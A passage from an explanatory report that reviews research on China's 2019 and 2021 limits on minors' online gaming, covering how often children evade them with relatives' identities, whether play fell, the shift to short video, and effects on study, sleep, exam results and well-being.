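Evaders had also played more before the rule, averaging about 265 minutes a day against 211 for the whole sample. Among children who said their parents' devices often interrupted time together, 20% evaded the limits, compared with 13% of the rest. Their adjusted odds of evading were 1.86 times as high, but with only 66 evaders in the study, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.06 and 3.28. Distracted parents may notice less, or their children may have easier access to devices and documents. Age, sex, hobbies and regular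 sport made no clear difference.

The odds of evading the rule were about half as high among children who felt restricted by it as among those who did not. This is probably because children who evade the rule, for example by using an adult account, have little to feel restricted by.

### Why other surveys find more evasion

Later surveys found much higher rates. Zhao reports three: a survey of parents by the Beijing News Think Tank, one by China's game publishing association, and a survey of minors by Tong Bicheng, a 17-year-old intern at a legal aid centre. Feng and colleagues instead asked adults to look back on their childhood.

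| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, December 2021 | 430 minors who had played at least 2 hours a day | Used a relative's identity or a rented account when blocked | 15% |
| Feng and colleagues, months after the 2021 rule | 1,786 adults whom the limits had affected as minors | Evaded the limits as minors | 38% |
| Game publishing association, 2023 | Respondents to an industry report | Used another person's identity, or a shared, bought or rented account | 46.5% |
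| Beijing News Think Tank, 2024 | 1,156 parents of children aged 8 to 18 | Had given a child their identity details for a game | 58.5% |
| Tong, reported in 2024 | 1,108 minors in eight counties | Registered with someone else's identity | Over 77% |

Zhou and colleagues probably understated evasion, partly because of how they recruited. Teachers introduced the survey in class and in parents' WeChat groups, and it asked children to admit to breaking a state rule. Some may have feared that a teacher or parent would see their answers, or that a parent who had lent a card would get into trouble. Taking part was voluntary, so children with something to hide could also ignore the survey.

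The wording of the question may have hidden more evasion. It asked what children did when a game was restricted, but a child whose account has always been in their mother's name is never restricted. Of the 105 children who did not feel restricted, 85 reported no evasion, which is odd for a group that used to play for hours every day. If all 85 were playing on adults' accounts, the share of evaders would rise from 15% to 35%. Some had surely lost interest or moved to other games, so 35% is too high an estimate for this group, but it shows how much evasion the question could have missed.

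Timing also matters because in December 2021 the rule was new and officials were pressing companies to enforce it, while by 2024 families had had three years to find ways round it. But Zhou and colleagues studied only keen players, who had the strongest motive to evade, so the evasion rate among all young gamers in late 2021 may have been lower than in their sample.

The higher figures also have problems. The 38% covers evasion at any time in childhood, mostly under the milder rules before 2021. Feng and colleagues recruited through friends, universities and chat groups, and their respondents were mostly women, with many respondents coming from two technical colleges. Their conclusion that the system does not work as designed is too sweeping, because 62% of the people it had affected did not report evading it. Among respondents whom the limits had affected, 29% of the 18-year-olds, who could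 have experienced the 2021 rule, had evaded the limits, compared with 44% of the older ones. This gives no sign that the stricter rule made evasion more common, although the 18-year-olds had spent only months under it.

The game publishing association represents companies that benefit if families are blamed for the remaining problem. Tong's survey covered counties that include rural areas, where Zhou and colleagues also found more evasion. Zhao does not explain how any of the three surveys chose its respondents. The 15% figure is best treated as a minimum for keen players in the first months. By 2023 or 2024, closer to half of young gamers may have been using an adult's identity or account, but the evidence is weak.

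The surveys agree much more closely on how minors get round the limits, which is mainly by using a relative's identity. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly six times as many children used a relative's identity as rented an account. Tong found that 56.6% of minors used a parent's identity and 12.8% a grandparent's, together about nine in ten of those who used someone else's. Sixth Tone's *China's Gaming Limit on Minors Sees 40 Million Fewer Players* (2022) reports that a 2022 Niko Partners survey of 250 teenagers and 1,000 parents also found that minors who exceeded three hours a week did so mainly with their parents' IDs.

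### When parents agree

Much of this evasion happens with a parent's knowledge. The 58.5% in the Beijing News survey are parents who said they had handed over their details themselves. No survey shows how many of the remaining cases involved children who deceived a relative and how many involved relatives who knew and did not stop them. The 14% in the study by Zhou and colleagues could include both.

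Some parents object more to the timetable than to the idea of a limit. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese industry body declares initial victory reducing video gaming addiction among minors* reported that more than 85% of parents in a 2022 industry survey approved of their children playing under supervision. Wang's granddaughters usually do homework, practise music or play outside between 8 and 9 p.m., so the one permitted hour is little use to them. They have more time for games during the day at weekends.

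More than half of the minors in Tong's survey said they would register under their own identity if they could play for nine hours a week at times they chose. That is slightly less than the ten and a half hours that the 2019 rule allowed in an ordinary week. They might not register in practice, but their answer suggests that the fixed hour, which makes the rule simple for companies to enforce, also gives families a reason to get round it.

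Stricter face checks would help most against children who secretly use an adult's identity card. They would do little when parents agree, since the parents can look into the camera themselves. The greater danger for these families is that lending an identity removes every protection at once. A mother who wants to allow half an hour of play on a Saturday afternoon has no lawful way to do so on her child's own account. If she lends her identity instead, the child can also play at 3 a.m. and spend without a cap.

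Regulators could let parents extend the hours on a minor's account while keeping the spending caps and the night-time ban. This would move some hidden play back onto minors' accounts and give companies a more accurate count of their underage players. It would also weaken the rule for parents who want the state to set the limits for them. Many had complained that the 2019 limits were too loose, and a child who can already keep asking until a parent hands over an identity card could get an extra hour the same way.

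## Whether minors played less

Minors probably did play less after the 2021 rule, but the fall was nowhere near the 90% that Tencent's figures suggest. Those figures leave out children who play on adults' accounts. Researchers have tried to capture this hidden play by analysing playing records for people of all ages and by surveying children about how much they play. The largest study of playing records found no fall, while nearly every survey found one.

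### Seven billion hours of play

The study that found no fall, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), mainly concerns the 2019 rule, which allowed minors 90 minutes a day. Its data came from Unity Technologies, which makes widely used software for building games and offers developers a tool that records how long each person plays. The researchers took records from Chinese internet addresses for the 11 weeks before the rule came into force on 1 November 2019 and the 11 weeks after, stopping in mid-January 2020 to avoid the Covid-19 lockdowns. The data cover 7.04 billion hours of play in more than a million games and about 2.4 billion player profiles. There are more profiles than people in China because the tool creates a separate profile for every game a person plays.

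Zendle and colleagues looked at how common heavy play was, which they deliberately defined strictly as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. Experts disagree on where heavy play begins, and other studies have used thresholds from two hours a day to 30 hours a week. The researchers also decided in advance that a change would matter in practice only if the odds of heavy play doubled or halved (an odds ratio of 2.0).

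Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% of profiles in an average week before the rule to 0.88% after it (an odds ratio of 1.14). With billions of profiles, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers relied on their threshold for a meaningful difference. They treated the rise as too small to matter and did not conclude that the rule had backfired. Heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland, Russia, Sweden and Ukraine over the same weeks.

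Other versions of the analysis produced similar results. Average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week per profile. When the researchers compared China with other places in East Asia, they found no significant change in average or heavy play. They also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks. People tend to tire of a game, and these players became less likely to play heavily over time, as a similar group had in 2017, when there was no new rule. After adjusting for this decline, their odds of playing heavily were 1.25 times as high after the rule took effect as before it. The researchers kept profiles that seemed to move abroad after 1 November, in case players were using software to hide their location.

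Reviewers of the paper asked for two more checks. The first repeated the analysis for the much stricter 2021 rule, using another 6.53 billion hours of play. Heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. The second looked for a rush of new accounts after the 2019 rule, which might mean that children were signing up again under false identities. Installations of games new to a device fell from 1.40 billion in the 11 weeks before the rule to 1.30 billion in the 11 weeks after. This makes a rush of new accounts unlikely, but the check would miss the most common form of evasion, in which a child uses a parent's details to log in to a game already on the phone.

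### Why a real fall could go unseen

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their data, and the full title of their paper restricts the finding to one segment of the industry. They still argue that the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. The data cannot support that conclusion for minors, because Unity's records do not include players' ages and most players are adults.

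Minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on Tencent's domestic games in September 2020. If their share of play in the Unity games was similar, and the rule had halved their playing time, total playing time would have fallen by only 3.2%, or about three minutes a week per profile. The recorded average rose by about seven minutes, so even if minors' play had halved, an increase of ten minutes per profile from adults' play would have been enough to produce that rise.

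The 6.4% may be too low for this purpose, because Tencent measured it when the 2019 rule was already in force and it leaves out children playing on adult accounts. But even if minors' true share was twice as high, halving their play would have lowered the average by only six minutes.

The threshold for heavy play, a halving of the odds, was even harder to reach. Minors would have had to make up about half of all heavy players, and all of them would have had to stop. If they made up 6.4% of heavy players, stopping them all would have cut the share of heavy profiles from 0.77% to 0.72%. Ordinary variation between weeks was far larger, with odds ratios from 0.61 to 1.68 when the researchers compared each week before the rule with each week after it. Even if every minor had obeyed the rule, the fall in heavy play would probably not have reached the threshold.

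The 2021 re-analysis also suggests that adults dominate the data. It compares the weeks from mid-June to the end of August, which include the school holidays, with the autumn term. Children tend to spend less time online in term, with or without a gaming rule. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy*, surveyed 546 Chinese students with an average age of 16 and found that their internet use fell between the summer holiday and the school term, then partly rebounded in the winter holiday. But play in the Unity data rose in the autumn. If the records are too coarse to show the end of the school holidays, they probably can't show the effect of the rule either.

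Three further features of the data make a fall hard to see:

- Each profile covers a single game. A child who plays three games for 90 minutes each breaks the 2019 rule and plays for four and a half hours a day, but appears as three moderate players.
- The group of 10,000 includes only people who kept playing a game every week. A child who gave up the game because of the rule would not be in it.
- Most of the games come from small developers. These companies may have ignored the rule, or children may have moved to their games from those of large companies that enforced it. In either case, play in this part of the market could hold steady or rise while minors' total play fell.

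Zendle and colleagues raise the last possibility but urge caution about it because the rise in heavy play was so small. Their results are evidence against the claim that the 2019 rule made heavy gaming noticeably rarer in the whole population. The government never aimed for that, because the rule did not apply to adults.

### Comparing minors with slightly older students

Wang separated minors from adults using the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey that Peking University runs every two years. He compared 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds in 2020 and 2022. The 2021 rule took effect between the two surveys and covered only the younger group.

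The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the older group's change from the minors' change. In a made-up example, minors' internet use falls from 250 to 200 minutes a day between the surveys, while the older group's falls from 260 to 250. The older group's ten-minute fall must have a cause other than the rule, such as schools reopening, which presumably affected the minors too. Subtracting 10 from 50 leaves 40 minutes as the estimated effect of the rule. The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount.

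Wang's 2025 working paper gives these results for high-school students:

- Minors' internet use fell by about 56 minutes a day relative to the older students, from an average of 259 minutes.
- The share who played any games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58%.
- The share who played every day fell by 8 to 9 points, from 24%.

The minors spent less time on the internet, but almost all of them stayed online. Adding 16- to 19-year-olds who were not in high school to the sample weakened the effect on gaming, and the change in the share who played at all was no longer distinguishable from zero. The evidence is therefore strongest for students, whom teachers and parents watch more closely.

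The effect also depended on family size. Internet use fell by about 89 minutes a day in households of up to four people, but Wang found no clear fall in larger ones. He suggests that parents in small families may supervise more closely, or that their children have fewer relatives whose accounts they can borrow. The second explanation fits the surveys of evasion, in which most evaders used a relative's identity. Family income and local internet coverage made no difference to the effect.

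In boarding schools, even 18-year-olds played less often, although the rule did not apply to them. The share of them who played daily fell by about 18 percentage points relative to 19-year-olds, probably because younger classmates were no longer available to play with. If so, the rule also reduced play in Wang's comparison group, and his main estimates may be too low.

Other problems could make the estimates too high. Both surveys took place during the pandemic, which disrupted children's routines. The students also reported their own habits, and Wang cites research in which the correlation between reported and logged screen time was only 0.38. Random mistakes would only make the estimates less precise, but a 17-year-old who knows that playing on a Tuesday breaks the rules has a reason to hide it that an 18-year-old does not. If minors hid their play, the estimates would exaggerate the effect.

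The fall of 56 minutes also looks too large to be due to the rule alone, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Wang calculates that a typical high-school student played for 1.23 hours a day under the 2019 rule. The 2021 rule allowed three hours a week, or 0.43 hours a day, so perfect compliance would have cut play by 48 minutes a day. Compliance was far from perfect, and Wang mentions reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account. Some students may also have spent less time online on other activities once their gaming was restricted, but the pandemic or underreporting probably explains part of the gap. A footnote in the working paper puts the fall at 77 minutes, which is even harder to explain.

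If the older students' habits stayed the same, about 15% of high-school minors were still playing every day in 2022. No minor can lawfully play an online game on a Monday, so these students were either playing offline games or evading the rule.

The 2019 rule was already in force during the 2020 survey, so Wang measured the effect of cutting the weekly allowance from ten and a half hours to three. Introducing limits could have a larger effect, but his data do not show whether it does. He also analysed the 2019 rule using the 2018 and 2020 surveys, but put the results in an appendix because the pandemic began between them.

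The *Journal of Development Economics* published the Wang study in 2026. The abstract gives no minutes or percentages. It still reports a sharp fall in gaming and internet use, but describes compliance as "substantial but incomplete" rather than "high", as in the working paper. The newer wording fits the evidence better.

### Phone records and underage friends

Evidence from phone records indirectly suggests that the 2019 rule changed minors' habits. *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,430 students at a university in southern China between 2018 and 2021. A mobile phone company supplied the time each student spent on each app every month, so the study did not rely on students' memory or honesty.

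The rule directly covered only 8% of these students, since most were already 18. But the company's records also showed whom the students called in the two months before university and how old those friends were. The average student had about four friends under 18. The researchers found that students with more underage friends cut their app use significantly right after the rule took effect.

The most likely explanation is that young people play in groups. *Honor of Kings* and other popular games depend on teams, and a 19-year-old has less reason to keep playing when younger friends on the team have to log out at 10 p.m. The finding is hard to explain if the rule made no difference to those friends. But it doesn't show how much less they played, because the analysis combined all apps, games made up only 12 of the students' 93 monthly hours, and the researchers had no records of play on computers.

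Barwick and colleagues studied different rules from Wang and used different data, but both studies found that a limit on a shared activity can also reduce use among people it does not cover.

### Children's own accounts of before and after

Zhou and colleagues surveyed children and found that 85% of keen players complied with the 2021 rule. Critics objected that the study covered only heavy gamers and ignored the 2019 rule. In response, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) analysed all 2,715 respondents to the survey, whose average age was just under 11. The pupils reported playing for 60 minutes a day before the rule and 44 minutes after it, and the researchers put compliance at 93.6%.

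An average of 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, which is difficult to reconcile with the finding that nearly all the pupils kept to the legal limit of three hours a week in online games. The researchers point out that pupils may have included offline games in their answers, which would explain some of the excess. Pupils may also have overestimated their playing time or played on a relative's account without reporting it.

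The pupils answered in December 2021 and had to remember how much they had played before September. If some of them thought of the summer holidays, they would have reported high figures, and the return to school would explain part of the apparent fall.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed the same 459 adolescents from a rural area, with an average age of 14, in September 2021, March 2022 and September 2022. They used a questionnaire on smartphone use to put 151 of them in an "addiction group" and the other 308 in a "non-addiction group".

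| Hours of smartphone games a week | September 2021 | March 2022 | September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction group | 3.52 | 3.19 | 2.63 |
| Non-addiction group | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.36 |

Yang and colleagues attribute this fall to the policies, but their study had no comparison group exempt from the rule. The children were a year older by the end and might have played less anyway because of exams or new interests.

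Regression to the mean is a likely explanation for the larger fall in the addiction group. The researchers formed the group from children who had scored high on one occasion. Some of these children always score high, but others answered after an unusually heavy week of gaming, and their later scores would drift back towards their normal level even if nothing had changed. The group's average addiction score fell from 41 to 30, below the cut-off for addiction, while the other group's score hardly changed.

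Combining the two groups removes most of this problem, because the sample included anyone who had ever played a smartphone game. The average for all 459 children fell from about 3.0 to 2.4 hours a week. Yang and colleagues may have missed an earlier drop, because they sent out the first questionnaire in the month the rule came into force, when the children were already playing for about as long as it allows. But the study had no comparison group, so the rule may not have caused even the measured fall.

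In the addiction group, 45% did not own a smartphone. They must have been playing on someone else's, probably often under the owner's identity.

### Industry and government surveys

In November 2022, China's game publishing association declared that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved". Its main evidence was that 75.49% of minors now played for less than three hours a week, up from 67.76% in 2021.

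The organisations behind the figure were not neutral. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) describes the association's game committee as a government-run body affiliated with the regulator that wrote the rule. The committee produced the report with Gamma Data, a Beijing research company. Game companies also stood to benefit from good news. Feng wrote in *Chinese industry body declares initial victory in reducing video game addiction* that the findings raised hopes that the government would ease its regulation of the industry. It is also unclear who the percentage covers. The China Project refers to young gamers, while Wang refers to minors who play for less than three hours or not at all. Counting children who never play would make the result look better.

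Even if the figures are accurate, about a quarter of the children were still playing for more than three hours a week, the legal maximum in an ordinary week, a year after the rule began. That share was down from 32% in 2021. According to the same report, around 15% of families with young gamers had found unapproved spending by a child. This share had also fallen since 2021, although the spending caps had not changed since 2019.

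The figures also show that the rule could directly affect only a minority of children, because about two-thirds were already playing for less than three hours a week in 2021. The 2019 rule was looser. Government survey data cited by Wang show that 24% of minors played mobile games for more than 90 minutes on weekdays in 2019. The rest could carry on as before, unless they played late at night. A limit that affects a minority of children can make a large difference to them and still change the average very little.

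Government surveys suggest that the share of minors who play games has not fallen permanently. The share playing mobile games was 59.2% in 2019, 53.2% in 2021 and 62.8% in an edition published in late 2023, though the editions may not have counted players in the same way. By contrast, Niko Partners' counts of youth gamers fell by about a third between 2020 and 2022. The rule does not forbid minors to play, so a child who cuts down from ten hours a week to two still counts as a player.

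### South Korea's night-time ban

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea had a milder limit, known as the Cinderella law, which prohibited game companies from serving children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. Zendle and colleagues report that an analysis of self-reported data suggested the restrictions did not reduce playing time. Yang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Choi and colleagues, which found that adolescents' internet use declined only in the first two years. South Korea repealed the law in 2021, the same year China tightened its own limits.

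China's 2021 rule could have succeeded even though the Korean ban failed. The Korean ban still let a 14-year-old play for 18 hours a day, and most children of that age are asleep for much of the other six. Anyone who used to play at 1 a.m. could legally play at 9 p.m. instead. The 2021 rule allows a Chinese child only three hours in an ordinary week, with no lawful way to make up the lost time on other days. The Korean ban is closer to the night-time part of China's 2019 rule, or to the night curfews that Thailand introduced in 2003 and Vietnam in 2011.

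The Korean experience is more useful as a warning against judging a ban too early. If researchers had stopped after two years, they might have called the ban a modest success. The Chinese studies of the 2021 rule measured only its early effects. Zhou and colleagues surveyed children after three months, Yang and colleagues followed them for a year, and Wang's second survey took place in the second half of 2022. Evasion may well have grown since then, as later surveys of it suggest.

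### How the findings fit together

The surveys of the 2021 rule use different measures, but the falls they found are similar in proportion.

| Survey | What fell | Starting level | Fall | Fall as a share of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | High-school minors who play any games | 58% | 10 to 11 points | 17–19% |
| Wang | High-school minors who play daily | 24% | 8 to 9 points | 33–38% |
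| Zhou and colleagues | Pupils' playing time | 60 minutes a day | 17 minutes | 28% |
| Yang and colleagues, both groups | Rural adolescents' playing time | 3.0 hours a week | 0.5 hours | 18% |
| Game publishing association | Minors playing more than 3 hours a week | 32% | 8 points | 24% |

The 2021 rule probably cut minors' playing time by between a fifth and a third in its first year. Most of the known errors, such as children hiding forbidden play or comparing their current play with the summer holidays, would make the surveys overstate the fall, so the lower end of the range is more likely than the upper. Wang's study deserves the most weight because it is the only one of these surveys with a comparison group, but it did not measure hours of play, so the estimate depends on weaker studies.

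This range is compatible with Tencent's much larger figure. Suppose play on recognised minors' accounts fell by 90% everywhere, while minors' total play fell by between a fifth and a third. Then between 63% and 78% of their original playing time must have been beyond the rule's reach, on adults' accounts, in offline games or with companies that did not enforce the limit. Some of it was already there before 2021, because the looser rule then in force also gave children a reason to borrow an identity. The proportion is high, but children who evade the rule tend to be those who play the most, so they account for a larger share of playing time than of players.

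A one-third drop in minors' play is also compatible with the Unity data. If minors accounted for 6.4% of all play, that drop would reduce the total by about 2%. Changes in adults' play could easily hide a reduction of that size, and average play in the Unity games rose by 17% after the 2021 rule.

The evidence for the 2019 rule is much thinner. The phone records suggest that it changed when or how much minors played, but nobody has reliably estimated the size of the change. The 2019 rule probably had less effect than the 2021 rule, because it allowed more than three times as many hours and most children were already within its daily limit.

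## Where the time went, and whether minors were better off

The regulator expected minors to replace games with exercise and social activities. Many watched short videos instead, although they probably spent less time online overall. In the first year of the 2021 rule, high-school students showed no clear gain in study time, grades or health, and some signs of being less happy. But the data are too imprecise and cover too short a period to rule out benefits.

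### Clues from app revenue

In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang looked for signs in iPhone app revenue that users had switched from games to other apps. He took the 1,500 apps that earned the most in China on 1 August 2021 and kept the 791 that were active for a year before and a year after the rule. He then compared changes in weekly revenue between May 2021 and March 2022, measuring games against all non-game apps and the other types of app against non-recreational apps.

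| Type of app | Change in revenue | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Games rated 9+ | −12% | Yes |
| Games rated 12+ | −3% | No |
| Books | +23% | Yes |
| Social media | +11% | No |
| Entertainment | +9% | No |
| Education | −17% | Yes |

Wang concludes that users moved from games to social media and e-books. The rise in social media revenue could easily be due to chance, so only the move to e-books has firm support.

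Even the significant results are weak evidence about minors, because the data include neither players' ages nor time spent. Qimai, an analytics company, estimates each app's revenue from App Store rankings and figures that partner apps supply. Wang uses revenue as a proxy for the number of active users, which assumes that spending per user stays constant. Apple's age ratings describe a game's content, and many adults play games rated 9+.

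Minors also spend too little to easily explain a 12% fall. They accounted for 4.8% of Tencent's receipts from domestic games in September 2020, so if that share was typical, losing all their spending would have cut revenue by about 5%. Games rated 9+ may have more young customers than most. The comparison with books probably also exaggerates the fall, since any money that moved from games to books lowered game revenue and raised book revenue.

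Adults may have driven the growth in books too. *第5次全国未成年人互联网使用情况调查报告* (2023), a national survey of 31,688 pupils by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) and the Communist Youth League, found that the share of underage internet users who regularly read online novels changed little, from about 21.5% in 2021 to 22.1% in 2022.

In 2021 the government was also cutting back homework and private tutoring, as the World Economic Forum noted, and this is probably why education apps lost revenue. Wang suggests that users turned their attention elsewhere, but demand for tutoring apps might have fallen without any gaming limit.

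The strongest sign of substitution in Wang's data is the timing. Game revenue fell mainly on weekdays, when minors may not play, while book and social media apps gained on weekdays and fell back towards their usual level at weekends. Tutoring reform or the pandemic would not obviously produce that pattern. Wang gives no figures for the pattern, so its size is unclear.

### The move to short video

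Surveys suggest that children replaced gaming with short video far more than with studying. In the 2022 industry report that described gaming addiction as "basically resolved", about 66% of minors spent some of their former gaming time on short-video apps and 48% on other online video, both up on the year before, according to Global Times' *Chinese minors' addiction to online games has been largely solved* (2022). Studying came fifth among the activities and outdoor events seventh, behind social media, texting friends and the short-video app Douyin, The China Project reported. Some children kept following games by watching livestreams of other people playing, according to The China Project's *After video game ban, Chinese kids turn to Douyin and livestreaming gamers*.

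These figures count children and do not measure how long they spent on each activity. A girl who replaced an hour of games with 10 minutes of Douyin and 50 minutes of football would still be among the 66%. Zhou and colleagues found that 59% of the keen players they surveyed watched short videos when a game was restricted, but they did not measure for how long either.

Short video was also growing before the rule. In the CNNIC surveys, the share of underage internet users who regularly watched it rose from 40.5% in 2018 to 47.6% in 2021 and 54.1% in 2022. Growth sped up around the time of the rule, but the share who regularly played games also rose, from 62.3% in 2021 to 67.8% in 2022, so children were not simply replacing games with short video.

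Researchers at Wuhan University surveyed 13,172 parents, and 67% said their children's smartphone addiction began after the pandemic moved classes online, according to Sixth Tone's *From Gaming to Scrolling, The War Against Screen Time Rages On*. In the same project, 69% of minors said they used their phones mainly for short videos.

Wang's survey study, which compared 16- and 17-year-olds with slightly older students, suggests that minors did not come close to replacing all their lost gaming time with video. Their total internet time fell by about 56 minutes a day relative to the older group, whereas full replacement would have left it unchanged. The share of minors who watched short videos every day rose by only 2 percentage points relative to the older students, with a margin of error of 13 points. That measure would miss daily viewers who began watching for longer, though the internet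 total would include their extra time.

The fall looks smaller in the averages from Wang's data. Minors' internet time dropped from 256 minutes a day in 2020 to 237 in 2022, while the older students' rose from 272 to 328, so the gap widened mostly because the older group went online more. The rule may have done more to keep minors' screen time from rising along with the older students' than to reduce it.

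The evidence suggests that children spent part of the freed time on short video and the rest offline. Younger children may have switched more. The surveys that found a large move to video included primary and middle school pupils, whom Wang's study left out.

### Limits on apps and phones

Video platforms' own limits on minors were looser than the gaming limits and easier to escape. Soon after the 2021 rule, Douyin restricted children under 14 to 40 minutes a day between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., Feng reported. That adds up to four hours and 40 minutes a week, more than the three hours the law allows for games. The cap did not cover 14- to 17-year-olds.

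Other platforms offered a "teenager mode", which the internet regulator had introduced in 2019. It typically also limited use to 40 minutes a day and blocked it at night. The Shanghai Consumers Council found that two video apps owned by ByteDance and Baidu still let minors in at night. Gan Wei, a father of four in Guangzhou, told Sixth Tone that his children easily got past the mode despite its password.

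In August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a minor mode built into phones. It would block most services overnight until 6 a.m., while emergency services and education apps kept working, and parents could relax the limits. The draft moved much of the work from app developers to device makers, according to Fortune (2023).

A limit on the whole phone handles substitution better than limits on each app, because the child cannot get around it by opening a different app. But it depends on whose phone the child is using. According to CNNIC, 91% of underage internet users went online by phone in 2022 but only 63% had their own, so more than a quarter were using somebody else's, probably with adult settings.

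### Study, sleep and grades

If minors did spend less time online, they could have spent some of the time saved on schoolwork or rest. Wang tested this with the same comparison he used for gaming. The table gives his estimates in everyday units, and the last column shows the range of effects that the data cannot rule out, using the usual 95% margin of error.

| Outcome for high-school minors | Estimated effect of the 2021 rule | Plausible range |
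|---|---|---|
| Study on weekdays | 14 minutes a day more | 37 fewer to 70 more |
| Study at weekends | 28 minutes a day less | 84 fewer to 40 more |
| Sleep | 20 minutes a night less | 37 fewer to 3 fewer |
| Exercise | 0.4 times a week less | 0.9 fewer to 0.4 more |
| Standing in class | 0.02 standard deviations lower | 0.29 lower to 0.26 higher |

None of these results amounts to a benefit. After Wang adjusted for the number of outcomes he tested, no effect, including the loss of sleep, was statistically significant. He describes that loss as about three minutes, but his model estimates proportional changes, and a 4.5% loss from a 7.66-hour night is about 20 minutes. The raw averages are also closer to 20 minutes, since minors slept 15 minutes less in 2022 than in 2020, while the older students slept slightly more.

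The ranges are wide because the analysis uses only about 1,000 interviews. On weekdays, minors could have spent all their freed time on homework without the survey detecting it.

Class standing is also a weak measure of learning. Students rated their own class rank on a five-point scale. If everyone in a class is under 18, the rule could improve everyone's work without changing anyone's rank.

Wang's published abstract reports no detectable short-run improvement in academic performance and no clear evidence of more study. *Screen time, test scores, and state control*, a newsletter article covering the research, instead reports that adolescents moved hours from gaming into study and earned better test scores.

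Children's own impressions are a little more favourable. In CNNIC's surveys, the share of underage internet users who said too much time online had set back their studies fell from 8.2% in 2021 to 4.4% in 2022. The gaming rule may have had nothing to do with the drop, since the question covered all internet use and there was no comparison group. The share who felt dependent on the internet was about 20% in both years.

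Children may also have become less sedentary. Bai Li and colleagues found that a set of Chinese regulations reduced children's sedentary behaviour, The Hippocratic Post reported. The regulations covered several settings at once, so it is hard to attribute the change to the gaming limit in particular.

### A mock exam in Binzhou

For a more objective measure of learning, Wang obtained the results of a practice college entrance exam in Binzhou, Shandong province. On 17 January 2022, 139 days after the rule began, 19,203 final-year students from 31 high schools took the exam.

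A student's birthday determined how much of the term they had spent under the rule. Students who were still 17 on exam day had been under it for all 139 days. Those who turned 18 in November had been free to play since then, and those who were already 18 in September had never been restricted. If freedom to play harms schoolwork, scores should fall more steeply with age among students who turned 18 during the term than among the 17-year-olds.

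A simple comparison suggested that students did worse once they turned 18 and the limits no longer applied. Scores fell by 0.16 standard deviations per year of age among 17-year-olds and by 0.44 among students who turned 18 during the term. Over one term the difference is 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Wang calculates that unrestricted students played about 111 more hours over the term, assuming typical habits and full compliance.

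The result was not statistically significant in a stricter test, which used only students within about ten weeks of their 18th birthday. The estimate had the same sign, but the margin of error ranged from a 0.20 standard deviation drop in scores over the term to a 0.36 rise. Other versions of the test gave very different estimates, including one with the opposite sign. In the working paper, Wang highlighted a county with high internet coverage, where unrestricted play seemed to do more harm. The published abstract reports no robust effect on exam results.

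Exam scores may also have been a poor measure of any benefit. These students were about to take the most important exam of their school lives, and many probably had little time for games whatever their age. The 17- and 18-year-olds also shared classrooms and sometimes dormitories. In boarding schools, the 18-year-olds had cut their daily gaming along with the 17-year-olds, which would narrow any difference in their scores.

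### Well-being

The survey results on happiness are the main evidence that the rule did harm. High-school minors' happiness and life satisfaction fell by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the older students. Their sadness, loneliness and low mood got slightly worse, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Minors' scores rose by half a point on a depression scale that runs from 8 to 32.

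Wang suggests that losing a favourite pastime may have left some teenagers frustrated or bored, which is plausible, particularly for those who used games to see their friends. But he compares two rounds of Peking University's national household survey that both took place during the pandemic, when lockdowns and exam pressure could have affected 16-year-olds and 19-year-olds differently. In the published abstract he calls the signs of lower well-being suggestive, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

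Self-rated physical health also fell, by 0.24 standard deviations, but probably not because of the rule. Minors' ratings had jumped in 2020, just before the comparison begins, and in 2022 they still compared better with older students' ratings than they had in 2018.

Children with the most serious problems could have gained even if the average child did not. Chen and colleagues found that students spent less time online in term than in the holidays, and that problematic internet use, meaning use that people struggle to control, was also lower in term. Students with more problematic use reported more distress. The researchers caution that holidays and growing older may explain part of the change, and suggest that meaningful activities and stable routines may work better than restricting gaming time alone.

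### What phone use did to university students

The best evidence that a cap could help comes from university students, most of whom were too old to be covered by China's. Barwick and colleagues had phone records for students at a university in southern China, along with their grades and, for those who found jobs, their starting wages.

Comparing heavy and light phone users would not show whether phones cause bad grades, because a failing student may turn to games for comfort. The researchers therefore looked for events that changed phone use but should not affect grades in any other way. One was the release of *Genshin Impact* in September 2020, which drew in students who had been heavy users before university more than it did other students. The other was the 2019 rule, which reduced phone use among students with many underage friends. Because the university assigned roommates at random,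 the researchers could also separate a roommate's influence from the tendency of similar people to live together.

A one-standard-deviation increase in a student's app use lowered grades in required courses by 36% of a standard deviation in the same semester, and starting wages by 2.3%. The same increase in roommates' app use lowered the student's grades by 23% of a standard deviation, partly by disrupting study and partly by leading the student to use the phone more. In location data, heavy users spent less time in study halls and missed more classes. In a separate set of hourly phone records, night-time use was linked to shorter sleep.

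Barwick and colleagues estimate that extending the three-hour weekly cap to university students would raise starting wages by 0.9%, or about 48 yuan a month on the average wage of 5,377 yuan. The average student played mobile games for 12 hours a month, slightly less than the cap would allow, so most of the gain would presumably go to a minority of heavy players. The gain could also be smaller in practice, because the harm came from app use in general and students who switched from games to video would still experience much of it.

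These were adults at one mid-ranking university, with far more control over their time than schoolchildren have. A 15-year-old who puts the phone down may have a parent or teacher nearby to suggest homework, but may also have less unsupervised time to regain.

### Why the first year does not settle it

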